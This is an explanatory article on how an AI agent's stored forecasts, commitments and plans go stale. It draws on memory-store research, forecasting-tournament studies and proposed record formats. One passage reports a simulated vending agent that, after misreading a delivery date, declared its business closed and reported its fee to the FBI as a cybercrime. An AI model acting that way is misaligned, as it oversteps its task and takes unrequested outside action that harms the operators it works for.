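# Keeping an AI agent's forecasts, commitments and plans up to date

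## What a standing prediction is and how it loses accuracy

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The large language model (LLM) takes an action, such as sending an email, querying a database, running code or placing an order, then reads the result and uses it to choose its next step. Some agents now run for months. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decide what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run shops and cafes within a year of the first machine.

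An agent that works for this long collects expectations about things like how many days a delivery takes, whether a rule is about to change, and how fast stock will sell. A *standing prediction* is a forecast, estimate or assumption about the future that the agent wrote down and still relies on. It may have been reasonable when the agent wrote it, but the text stays the same as conditions change, and the agent will keep acting on it until something prompts it to check again.

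### Why old notes steer new actions

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next by itself. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, begins with a fresh window. Anything the agent will need in later sessions has to go into a *memory store*, the notes it keeps outside the model and reads back in.

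These stores are fairly simple. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early test in which agents run a simulated vending machine, gave each agent the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, a scratchpad, a table of labelled values and a collection of texts it could search by meaning. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put newer models in charge of 20 simulated machines for 180 days and gave them a notebook for observations, plans and findings, which they could overwrite freely.

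The agent usually reads its old notes before it does any new work. When a developer switches on Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the system automatically instructs Claude to view its memory directory before doing anything else, and warns that its context might reset at any moment. Reading the notes first keeps each session from starting the job from scratch, but it also means the agent sees what earlier sessions believed before it has looked at anything else. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one faulty record can alter a claim, then the tool calls that follow from the claim, then the answer, and finally a new note that the agent writes based on all of these.

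An agent that writes "supplier A delivers in 12 days" knows where the number came from, but in a later session it sees only that sentence, sometimes without a date. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has an explicit rule against putting timestamps, dates or session references in its lasting notes, which it gets back in full after every reset. In many current systems, according to *Agent Memory* (2026), entries accumulate indefinitely with no policy for keeping them fresh. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time, but those are the notes that do the least harm. The rule would never remove a wrong delivery time that the agent reads every morning.

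### Four entries written on 1 March

Suppose a company has an agent buy one of its products from suppliers. On 1 March the agent writes four entries:

- Supplier A delivers in 12 days.
- There is a 40% chance that a tariff on the product takes effect within 100 days, by 9 June.
- I promised the sales team to tell them by 15 April whether we will reorder.
- Reorder from supplier A when stock falls below 500 units.

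Assume that all four are right, or as right as anyone could make them on that day.

The delivery time is an *estimate*, a value for a quantity that the agent can't know exactly. It goes out of date when the quantity changes. The tariff entry is a *forecast*, here a probability that something happens by a stated date. It goes out of date when the evidence supports a different probability. Whether or not the tariff arrives, the outcome alone wouldn't show that 40% was a bad number.

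The promise to the sales team is a *commitment*: the agent has told somebody what it will do. The reorder rule is a *plan*, a course of action the agent intends to follow. Neither describes the world, so neither can be false the way "12 days" can. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because an estimate has to match the world, whereas an agent tries to make the world match its plan. A plan goes out of date when following it no longer gets the agent what it wanted. A commitment goes out of date when its deadline has passed or the sales team no longer needs the answer. A change in the agent's preferences alone does not make a commitment out of date, since the sales team may have arranged its own work around the promise.

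Plans and commitments also contain implicit standing predictions. For example, an entry might be a plan to reorder a product when stock falls to 500 units. If the company sells 40 units a day, that stock lasts 12.5 days, just long enough to cover a 12-day delivery. The threshold is right only while the sales rate and delivery time both hold, and neither number appears in the entry.

### What staleness is not

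An entry is *stale* if it was right, or reasonable, when the agent wrote it and no longer is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a formal version for the facts a model picks up in training. The staleness of a fact $f$ is

$$\tau(f) = P(\,f \text{ no longer holds at } t_1 \mid f \text{ held at } t_0\,)$$

where $t_0$ is the cutoff, the date the training data ends, and $t_1$ is the date somebody asks. For a memory store, put the date of writing in place of the cutoff. The condition after the bar matters most here, because it keeps out every entry that was wrong from the start. If the supplier's email gave 21 days and the agent copied down 12, the entry is an error, and it was an error on 1 March. More care that morning would have prevented it. No amount of care on 1 March prevents an entry from going stale on 20 March.

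An agent can also fail because it never knew something. If it has no entry for the delivery time, it has to ask or guess, but it can at least notice the gap. Forgetting means that the agent knew the information and then lost it. This can happen in compaction, where the system summarises a long conversation to free up space and drops a detail that matters later. It also happens when the note still exists but the search doesn't find it. These failures can look alike from the outside, because in each case the agent gives a bad answer. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had to record every operation of four memory systems to tell where a failure began, since a mistake in storing, updating or deleting a note may surface only much later, when the agent needs the note.

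Updates can go wrong in two ways that also need separating. *HaluMem* (2025) counts *missed* updates, where the system leaves an outdated entry unchanged, separately from *wrong* ones, where it changes the entry to something that was never true.

Staleness is the hardest of these problems for an agent to notice, because the agent has an answer and the answer came from a sound source. It's also common when old versions of a fact remain stored. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team an athlete plays for, and asked for the current one. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and an altogether wrong fact first for 0.6%. The search almost always found the right subject but couldn't distinguish old versions from new ones, because both resemble the question equally well. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval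 Memory* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of any representation of time in this kind of memory.

An agent may use an old fact, such as an outdated delivery time, even when the new one is in its context. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four statements for each question, always including the latest version of the relevant fact, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When one of those three was the obsolete version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the weaker model and 87.8% for the stronger. The effect may be somewhat inflated, because the obsolete versions often matched common knowledge and the updates were invented. For example, the old fact named the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and the new one named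 somebody else.

### Four ways an entry goes stale

Most simply, a prediction loses accuracy when the world changes. On 20 March supplier A closes its nearest warehouse and deliveries start taking 20 days, but nobody tells the agent. Its estimate from 1 March is now off by eight days, though the agent has made no mistake. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) describes a simulated world in which paths close and prices change without any announcement. In that world, an agent's success rate on steps that relied on its notes fell from 85.8% to 6.3% once the recorded facts had changed.

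Sometimes an agent receives new information that makes an old entry false without mentioning it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an *implicit conflict*. They give the example of a user who once named Seattle as home and later talks about arranging utilities for a flat in Portland. The purchasing agent would face an implicit conflict if supplier A's invoices started showing the address of a warehouse much further away.

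An entry can also go stale and mislead the next session because a date passes, even if nothing about the product, the supplier or the tariff has changed. The note about the sales team records a promise to answer by 15 April. After that date, the note doesn't show whether the agent kept the promise. The agent may have answered on 10 April, in a session that ended before it could update the file.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an expected event has happened because its date has come. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, suppliers confirmed each order with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agents assumed the goods were in stock and tried to fill the machine, though the delivery might not come until later in the day. The attempt failed, and several agents never recovered. One, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declared the business closed and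 then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Such extreme reactions are particular to models of that period, early 2025, but the initial mistake is more ordinary. An expected arrival date is a prediction, and its arrival is a reason to check whether the goods are in the storeroom.

The tariff forecast loses accuracy even if nothing happens, because there is less time left for the tariff to take effect. On 1 March there were 100 days left. If the tariff hasn't taken effect by 20 April, only 50 days are left, and 40% is too high. If the chance per day is constant, the forecast should now be about 23%, and on 8 June, with one day to go, about 0.5%. The chance per day won't always be constant. For example, if the government had announced on 1 March that it would decide on 1 June, the absence of a tariff in April would be no evidence either way, and the forecast could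 stay at 40%. But an agent should have a reason like this for leaving its forecast unchanged.

Finally, something the entry depends on may change. The reorder plan is the clearest example. Once deliveries take 20 days, a stock of 500 units runs out after twelve and a half days, and the company has nothing to sell for about a week. But no one has mentioned the threshold of 500, so an agent may correct the delivery time to 20 days and leave the plan unchanged. Chao and colleagues treat this as the harder form of implicit conflict. Their example is a user who cycles to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention commuting, so the assistant has to infer that its advice on the commute should change.

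Newer models still follow plans long after they stop making sense. In one AutoVend run, an agent based on Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between day 136 and day 169. Some of those products had sold nothing in that period. The agent bought 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already held 2,158. Shi and colleagues picked this case out by reading through the runs, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often. The agent seems to have based its plan on an assumption about demand and never reconsidered the plan.

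The causes can also occur together. If the tariff takes effect on 5 April, the forecast becomes a fact, supplier A may no longer be the cheapest choice, and the sales team should still get its answer, though perhaps a different one.

### What a stale forecast costs

For forecasts there is a standard way to put a number on the damage. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

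$$(p - o)^2$$

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The agent's 40% scores $(0.40 - 0)^2 = 0.16$ if no tariff takes effect by 9 June and $(0.40 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ if one does. A single score can't show whether 40% was a sensible forecast, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, a forecaster can expect the lowest average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

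Now take 20 April, with no tariff yet and a true chance of about 22.5%. An agent that still holds 40% should expect a score of

$$0.225 \times 0.36 + 0.775 \times 0.16 \approx 0.205$$

An agent that has revised its forecast to 22.5% should expect a score of about 0.174. Holding 40% for seven weeks without an update adds an expected penalty of about 0.03, the square of the distance between the two forecasts, $(0.40 - 0.225)^2$. That penalty is small, but it grows with the square of the distance. If the agent still holds 40% on 8 June, the expected penalty is about 0.156, five times as much.

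## What forecasting tournaments show about forecasts left unrevised

The tariff example uses assumed probabilities, so it shows how the harm from a stale forecast grows, but not how much forecasters lose in practice by not revising their forecasts. Forecasting tournaments give a better idea of that, because thousands of people put probabilities on real events, the organisers log every change with its date, and many forecasters never return to a question after answering it.

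Much of the evidence comes from one tournament, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored from 2011 to 2015 and a research team called the Good Judgment Project won. It ran for four seasons of nine to ten months, each with more than 100 questions, mostly about geopolitics. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, gives the example of a question from 1 September 2011 about whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months, which it did not.

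### How the scoring carries a forecast forward

Forecasters could change a probability at any time until the question closed. The project scored them for every day after their first forecast, reusing their last number on days when they entered nothing new. Satopää and colleagues, who analyse the same data, state the underlying assumption that a forecaster who doesn't update on a given day still believes the same thing. Some of those forecasters had probably just stopped thinking about the question.

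The project used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no". It runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question it is twice $(p - o)^2$. Suppose one forecaster gives Serbia 30% on the first day and never revises it. Each of the 120 or so days then scores $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$, so the average is also 0.18. Another forecaster also starts at 30% but moves to 10% after two months. The later days score only 0.02, which lowers the average to 0.10.

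An agent that keeps acting on an old number also pays for it day by day, but through its decisions.

### Who revises, and how accurate they are

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) looked for habits associated with accuracy in the project's data, which covered over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. They measured separately how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved each time, and how often they confirmed a forecast by re-entering the same number. In their example, a forecaster puts 25% on Bashar al-Assad losing the Syrian presidency by a given date, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. One of the four entries is a confirmation, and the other three count as separate forecasts, with an average move of 28 percentage points.

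The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. On average, even these people revised their forecasts on only 43 of the 113 questions they answered. They made about two forecasts per question, although half the questions stayed open for 81 days or longer.

Hard questions might attract more revisions and also produce worse scores, so Atanasov and colleagues compared each forecaster with others on the same question. They also measured each forecaster's habits on a random half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The scores below are their model's predictions for an untrained forecaster who is average in every respect but one. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.

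| Habit | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1, scoring 0.39 | 1.7, scoring 0.36 | 2.8, scoring 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points, scoring 0.33 | 20 points, scoring 0.36 | 31 points, scoring 0.39 |
| Share of entries that only confirm | 1%, scoring 0.35 | 19%, scoring 0.36 | 37%, scoring 0.37 |

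The best forecasters therefore revised often and in small steps. This doesn't show that smaller changes improve accuracy, because people who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts and had less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes by up to 30% made scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% made scores 0.3% better. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes. A rule that limits how far an agent may move a forecast would probably do harm.

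Forecasters who revised frequently started with forecasts no better than anyone else's, but how often someone revised was the best predictor of how good their last forecast would be.

The result on confirmations is the weakest of the three. On its own, the habit of confirming has almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03 or 0.04). The link appears in comparisons of people who revise equally often, and it is no longer statistically clear among the tournament's elite forecasters. One forecaster might read the news, find nothing relevant and enter 25% again, while another enters 25% again without looking. Both look the same in the data, so the result gives no reason to think that checking a forecast and keeping it is a bad habit.

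### Does revising cause the improvement?

People who revise often may simply be better or more diligent forecasters. How often a person revised was close to a fixed trait, with a correlation of 0.98 between their rate on one half of their questions and their rate on the other half. Frequent revisers also logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Any of these might lead to both the revisions and the accuracy.

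A later competition helps narrow this down. The forecasting company Good Judgment Inc ran it on its public site from February to September 2021 with Adam Grant, a Wharton business school professor. *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022) reports on 20,517 forecasts that 2,274 people made on 25 questions. The site carried forecasts forward as the earlier tournament had. People who forecast once on a question had an average score of 0.46, and those who revised once averaged 0.33, where lower is better. Further revisions went with better scores, but the improvement was smaller each time.

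Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a forecast made in February still counts in June but reflects only what its author knew in February. Karvetski therefore compared first forecasts with revised ones made on the same question and the same day. The revised forecasts still did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.362. The gap was wider among people who had joined the site only around the start of the challenge, at 0.220 against 0.367. Long experience can't explain the gap among these newcomers, but diligence still could, because those who returned to a question may have been keener.

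Karvetski also compared people with themselves, using 1,921 cases in which somebody revised a first forecast within 30 days. The largest gains came from revisions made on the same day as the original. Little news can have arrived in those few hours, and forecasters' comments suggest other reasons for the gains. Some had misread the question or entered the wrong number, some had read other people's forecasts, and some had done more research. The gain was smaller for revisions a few days later, then grew again after about ten days as new information built up. People chose when to revise, often because they had noticed a problem, so a revision at a random moment would probably help less.

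A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence, but about training in forecasting rather than updating alone. At the start of each Good Judgment Project season, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training. It taught them to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combine sources that disagree, and update on new information. Training improved accuracy by 8–10%. Trained forecasters also made 15% more forecasts per question, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen if training had no effect on frequency (p = 0.075). Their changes were 12% smaller, and the evidence for this is stronger (p = 0.012).

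Atanasov and colleagues estimate that more frequent revising accounts for 17% of the benefit of training, with a margin of error that runs from just below zero to 35%, and that smaller changes account for 29%. But the researchers assigned only the training at random. A course that teaches base rates will improve first forecasts, which then need smaller corrections, so the smaller changes may result from the benefit rather than cause it. To settle the question, a study would have to tell a random half of the forecasters to revisit their questions every week, which neither study did. Revising probably helps. The size of the effect is unclear, but it is certainly smaller than the gap between 0.46 and 0.33.

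### Old forecasts and late forecasts

Comparisons between early and late forecasts are also hard to interpret. Late forecasts do better partly because early ones miss everything that happened after they were made, and partly because the question has become easier. Only the first effect results from failing to revise.

The tariff forecast shows roughly how much of an improvement in score comes from revising. On 1 March its expected score was 0.24, on the scale from 0 to 1. By 20 April the expected score for an agent that has revised is about 0.174, an improvement of 0.066. An agent that still holds 40% has also improved, by 0.035 to about 0.205, because "no" has become more likely. The remaining 0.031, the penalty worked out earlier, comes from changing the number.

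Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, treat this dependence on time as a general problem for anyone who collects forecasts. Forecasts of a share price on a given date should improve as the date approaches, and forecasts of a tournament's winner should improve with each round, so somebody who joins late will look more skilled than somebody who answered at the start. They use data from volunteers who forecast geopolitical events weeks or months ahead, and from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where the horizon can be several years. One remedy they examine is to judge people by a statistical model instead of their raw scores.

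*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, analysed forecasts from Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, and PredictionBook, a smaller prediction site. On both, forecasts on a given question were more accurate nearer to its resolution. Comparing questions that resolve soon with questions that resolve far in the future showed no clear pattern on Metaculus and none on PredictionBook. Questions differ in difficulty as well as in how far away they resolve, so an agent's accurate one-week forecasts about stock are weak evidence of how accurate its six-month forecasts about tariffs will be.

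Atanasov and colleagues estimated both effects in a model of individual forecasts. A forecast made on the day a question closes is about 0.73 standard deviations better than one made on the day it opens, while each further forecast by the same person adds only about 0.01. Someone who first forecasts on day 70 thus does nearly as well as someone revising an earlier answer that day. This also suggests that a good part of Karvetski's same-day gap is due to the kind of people who revise.

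A forecaster who has already answered can get the benefit of forecasting later only by changing the answer, so the figure of 0.01 is not a reason to avoid revising.

### What to do with other people's old forecasts

A platform that combines many people's forecasts has the same problem, because on any given day some of those people forecast that morning and others haven't looked at the question for months. The platform can't make them revise their forecasts, but it can choose how much weight to give each one.

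In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay take two simple rules from Himmelstein and colleagues. The first, *exponential discounting*, reduces a forecast's weight by a fixed percentage for each step back in time. The second keeps only the most recent 20% of forecasts. Both rules use age to measure how outdated a forecast is, whether or not anything has happened since it was made.

Hassoun and colleagues' own method looks for the moment when the crowd last changed its mind. It begins with a fixed chance, one in ten in their tests, that a change occurred between any two consecutive forecasts. It then tries each possible dividing point, sorts the forecasts before and after it into five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and calculates how well two separate distributions would explain the counts. Bayes' theorem combines this with the starting assumption to give a probability for each dividing point.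 A forecast made at time $s$ gets the weight

$$w(s) = P(\text{the last change came before } s)$$

and the combined forecast is the weighted median, the value at which half of the total weight lies on either side. If the crowd moved sharply at one point, forecasts from before then count for almost nothing. If there was no obvious change, the weights stay close to exponential discounting.

To see the difference, suppose five analysts forecast the tariff one after another, and the government publishes a draft order after the third forecast. Exponential discounting here cuts a forecast's weight by a fifth for each newer forecast. For Kairosis, assume an 80% probability that the last change came just after the third forecast and 5% for each of the four other positions, including before the first forecast. With so few forecasts, the method's real estimate would be much less certain, but the arithmetic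 is the same.

| Forecast, oldest first | Equal weight | Exponential weight | Kairosis weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 35% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Weighted average** | **54%** | **59%** | **70%** |

The weighted median under Kairosis is also 70%. Keeping only the most recent 20% of forecasts would leave one analyst's forecast of 80%. If there had been no draft order and all five analysts had given forecasts between 35% and 45%, exponential discounting would still cut the weight of the oldest forecast by 59%, even though nothing had happened to make it worse.

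Hassoun and colleagues tested the methods on 650 Metaculus questions with an average of 893 forecasts each, scoring every method early, midway and late in each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the plain median of all forecasts scored 0.143. The median of the most recent 20% scored the same, exponential discounting did slightly worse at 0.151, and Kairosis did best at 0.137. On a measure of improvement relative to the plain median, only Kairosis improved, while the most-recent-20% rule and exponential discounting both did worse.

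Favouring recent forecasts didn't help, perhaps because discarding old ones makes the crowd smaller. A crowd is accurate partly because individual errors cancel out, and this works less well with fewer people. Himmelstein and colleagues describe this as a balance between recency and crowd size. The exponential rule in this test halved a forecast's weight every six or seven forecasts, so the result depended mostly on the last few dozen out of hundreds. Hassoun and colleagues report, though, that the exact rate made little difference as long as it wasn't extreme.

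Kairosis also reproduces the crowd's errors. On some questions, forecasters overreacted to news that carried no real information, and the method tracked them because it detects only that forecasts changed, not whether the change was justified.

### Reaffirming and withdrawing a forecast

On Metaculus, a forecast stays in force until the forecaster changes it, and the main scores average over the whole life of the question. A forecast that stands for one hour counts a twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question on which a forecaster starts on day 2 and revises on days 3 and 5. The forecast from day 3 earns 49 points that day and another 49 on day 4.

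Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button the platform added for forecasters who revisit a question and still agree with their last prediction. The list of questions shows each forecaster's last prediction and its date. Pressing "Reaffirm Prediction" enters the same value again with today's date. Forecasters can sort the list by oldest prediction, and the questions they reaffirm move to the bottom, so those with the oldest predictions stay at the top.

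Reaffirming a forecast doesn't change the forecaster's own score, since the old number would have stood anyway. It does affect the crowd's forecast, which Metaculus' *FAQ* describes as a median that gives more weight to recent predictions. Without the button, a forecaster who checked yesterday and kept 25% would look the same as one who entered 25% in spring and forgot about it. The button in effect records a *last-checked time*, separate from the time the forecast was last changed. But if people press it without reviewing their forecasts, old opinions get the same weight as new ones.

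Metaculus also lets people withdraw a forecast they don't want to be responsible for keeping up to date. Once they withdraw, they have no standing forecast on that question and stop earning or losing points. In the FAQ's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the crowd's forecast is 60%. The person at 60% withdraws at the end of day 3, and the crowd's forecast becomes 50% on day 4. The record for days 1 to 3 doesn't change, and the person who withdrew keeps the points from those days.

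Forecasters have to choose to withdraw a forecast, so withdrawal doesn't help with forecasts they have forgotten. An agent could do the same by marking an old entry as one it no longer relies on, which is more honest than leaving "40%" in the notes and takes less effort than working out a new number.

### Whether AI forecasters revise

In 2023, GPT-4 took part in a Metaculus tournament without revising any of its forecasts. The platform's main AI tournaments still don't require bots to update their forecasts. Metaculus told bot makers this in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* and repeated it for the summer season (Metaculus, 2026). These competitions are large, with 173 bots forecasting on 297 scored questions in spring 2026, according to Metaculus.

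Bots may revise their forecasts if their makers want them to, but the scoring gives them little reason to. Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters by *spot scores*, which count only the forecast that stands at one moment, usually when the platform reveals the crowd's forecast. Revising a forecast after that moment doesn't change its spot score, even if the revision responds to important news. The results therefore show how well AI systems forecast when asked a question, but not how well they keep a forecast up to date over three months.

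The exception is Market Pulse, a smaller competition with prizes of $7,000 to $7,500 a season in 2026, in which bots have to keep updating their forecasts while each question is open. Even its rankings wouldn't isolate the effect of revising, because the bots differ in many other ways. Measuring that effect would require running one bot twice on the same questions, once with its first forecasts frozen and once with revisions, and scoring both versions every day.

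### What applies to an agent

Until somebody runs that comparison, most of the evidence about revising forecasts comes from people. Like a human forecaster, an agent benefits from later information only if it goes back to the forecast. Karvetski's same-day revisions suggest that an agent might also gain from rereading a forecast soon after writing it, since it too can misread a question or enter the wrong number.

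The tournament questions are less similar to an agent's forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, timing mattered for 92% of questions, and where there was a status quo, it held 77% of the time. A forecaster could improve on many of these just by lowering the probability of change as the deadline approached. To check whether this explained their results, Atanasov and colleagues separately analyzed questions where either something changed or timing didn't matter. Frequent revisers were more accurate there too, by a similar margin, but the evidence was weaker and came from only 165 people. Those questions are the better comparison for an entry like "supplier A delivers in 12 days", which has no deadline.

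Most of the tournament's questions also concerned situations in which information arrived gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where a single event can sharply change the right forecast, as in sport or drug trials. The supplier's warehouse closure is such an event, so the forecast should go from 12 days to 20 at once. An agent that had learned to prefer small revisions would order late several times before its forecast reached 20.

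The link between frequency and accuracy doesn't mean that an agent should forecast again every morning. The people who revised often also read more news. A language model that answers the same question again with no new information may well give a different number, but the difference is noise. Revising more often probably also has diminishing returns. The project's "superforecasters", the top 2% of each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question instead of two, and among them the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically clear.

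Atanasov and colleagues contrast their results with those of Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), who studied experts adjusting a statistical model's forecasts for supply-chain planning. In that study, small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones made them better. One explanation Atanasov and colleagues offer is that tournament forecasters were revising their own estimates and had some insight into how they had reached them, which helped them judge how far to trust the old number. The experts had no such insight into the model's forecast. An agent can easily lose this insight into its own forecasts. If its notes contain only "40%", its position is closer to that of the experts, even though it wrote the number itself. If it then reads that the trade minister favours the tariff, it can't tell whether the 40% already takes that into account.

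## Recording an entry so that it can be checked later

On 1 March the agent could have added one line to its tariff forecast to record that the 40% took account of a consultation notice from 24 February and an interview with the trade minister from 27 February. If it read about the minister's support in a later session, it would then know that the forecast already included it. Most of the information needed to check an entry is at hand when the agent writes it but hard to recover afterwards.

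### What each field is for

Each entry should make a claim that the agent can check against the world, such as "supplier A delivers within 12 days of an order" rather than "supplier A is quick", which no observation clearly contradicts. Dates in the claim should be calendar dates because, as the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) points out, an expression like "last Friday" becomes ambiguous across several sessions. Each entry should also contain a single claim. If the agent writes "supplier A is the cheapest and delivers within 12 days" as one entry, it can't record that it has checked only the price. In ERRAND, Wu and colleagues tie every note to *atoms*, facts that the agent can check one at a time, and treat the note as suspect once any of its atoms becomes suspect.

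An estimate needs a range. Without one, the agent can't tell whether a delivery on day 14 contradicts an estimate of 12 days or is ordinary variation. A forecast needs a probability, or nobody can score it afterwards.

Three dates describe the age of an entry: when the fact held, when the agent wrote it down, and when the agent last compared it with the world. The last-checked date serves the same purpose as Metaculus' button for reaffirming a forecast. The date of the last edit can't replace it, because correcting a spelling mistake would make an old entry look recently checked. The last-checked date should be the date of the evidence. If an agent opens an email on 1 March that was sent on 26 February, it should record 26 February, because the email shows how long deliveries took on that date.

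The agent has to settle the entry, or at least look at it again, by the resolve-by date. Without this date, the tariff forecast goes unscored and the promise to the sales team can pass its deadline unnoticed. Wu and colleagues use a resolve-by date to keep their agent from putting off a check indefinitely. An estimate has no natural end, so it gets a review date instead. A *change rate*, the chance per day or week that the fact stops being true, lets the agent trust a month-old delivery time less than a month-old company name.

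A provenance link is easy to confuse with a list of what the entry depends on. The link points to past evidence, which doesn't change, so supplier A's email will always be the source of "12 days". The reorder plan depends on the delivery time and daily sales, and it has to change when they do. The agent should also write down in advance what would overturn an entry, because a later session may not recognize it. The session that made the tariff forecast had the arguments in its context window, but a session that comes across a draft order in April may not connect it with the forecast.

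When an agent records a commitment, it has to include who it made the promise to. Otherwise it can't ask whether that person still needs what it promised, or warn them of a delay. The entry also needs a place to record that the agent has kept the promise.

With all the fields filled in, the four entries might look like this on 1 March. The sources and rates are invented.

| Field | Delivery time | Tariff forecast | Promise | Reorder plan |
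|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Supplier A delivers within 12 days of an order | The tariff takes effect by 9 June | I will tell the sales team whether we will reorder | Reorder from supplier A when stock falls below 500 units |
| Probability or range | 10–14 days for 90% of orders | 40% | None | None |
| True from | 26 February | 1 March, for the probability | 1 March | 1 March |
| Written | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
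| Last checked | 26 February | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Resolve by | Review on 1 April | 9 June | 15 April | Review on 1 April |
| Change rate | 1% a day | 0.5% a day that the tariff takes effect | None | Follows from the entries below |
| Source | Supplier A's email of 26 February: "delivery in 12 days" | Consultation notice of 24 February; minister's interview of 27 February | My message to the sales team, 1 March | Sales report of 28 February: 40 units a day |
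| Rests on | Supplier A's nearest warehouse staying open | The government deciding before the summer | A current delivery time and tariff forecast | 12-day delivery; sales of 40 units a day; supplier A being cheapest |
| Overturned by | Two late deliveries in a row; an invoice from another warehouse | A draft order; an end to the consultation | The sales team no longer needing an answer | Daily sales times delivery days exceeding 500 |
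| Made to | None | None | Head of sales | None |
| Status | Current | Open | Open; link the answer here once sent | In force |

The agent can compute whether the last condition on the reorder plan still holds. If it corrects the delivery time to 20 days and repeats the multiplication, it gets 800 and can see that the plan no longer works.

### When a fact held and when the agent stored it

Suppose supplier A mentions on 25 March that it closed its warehouse on 20 March, and that deliveries have taken 20 days since then. The agent now has to record both dates. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) uses the database terms for them. *Valid time* is when a fact was true in the world, and *transaction time* is when the system stored or changed it. A store that keeps both is *bitemporal*. To update a fact, the store closes the old version and adds a new one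 without deleting anything.

| Version | True from | True until | Stored | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 26 February | 20 March | 1 March | 25 March |
| 20 days | 20 March | Open | 25 March | Open |

If the agent ordered goods on 22 March and expected them on 3 April, this history explains why they came late. The estimate was already wrong on 22 March, but the agent didn't find out until three days later. Checking the estimate more often might have prevented the problem, but reading the notes more carefully would not have. The table also shows that the arrival dates of all orders placed from 20 to 25 March need recalculating. If the agent had simply replaced "12" with "20", the expected arrival date for the 22 March order would look like a mistake in arithmetic.

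*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely discussed design of this kind, which the company Zep sells as a memory service. The system keeps each incoming message as an *episode*. A language model extracts facts from the episode, and the system stores each fact as a link between two things, such as a person and an employer, with pointers back to the episode. Every fact has four timestamps, which correspond to the four date columns above. When a new fact comes in, a language model compares it with related stored facts. If the new fact contradicts an old one over the same period, the system sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date.

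The evidence that this helps is mixed. Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a set of questions about chat histories that average 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 60.2% correctly when given the whole history and 71.2% when given about 1,600 tokens from Zep. On questions about facts that had changed, its score rose from 78.2% to 83.3%, but the score of the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 76.9% to 74.4%. They didn't test Zep without its timestamps, so the results don't show how much the timestamps contributed.

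The start date is often a guess. Zep's documentation page *Facts* describes a message sent on 15 May 2025. If it reads "Bob started working at Acme one week ago", Zep dates the fact from 8 May. If it reads "Bob works at Acme", Zep dates the fact from 15 May, however long Bob has been there. Likewise, if supplier A had written on 25 March only that deliveries take 20 days, the history would show 12 days as correct until 25 March, and the order of 22 March would look sound.

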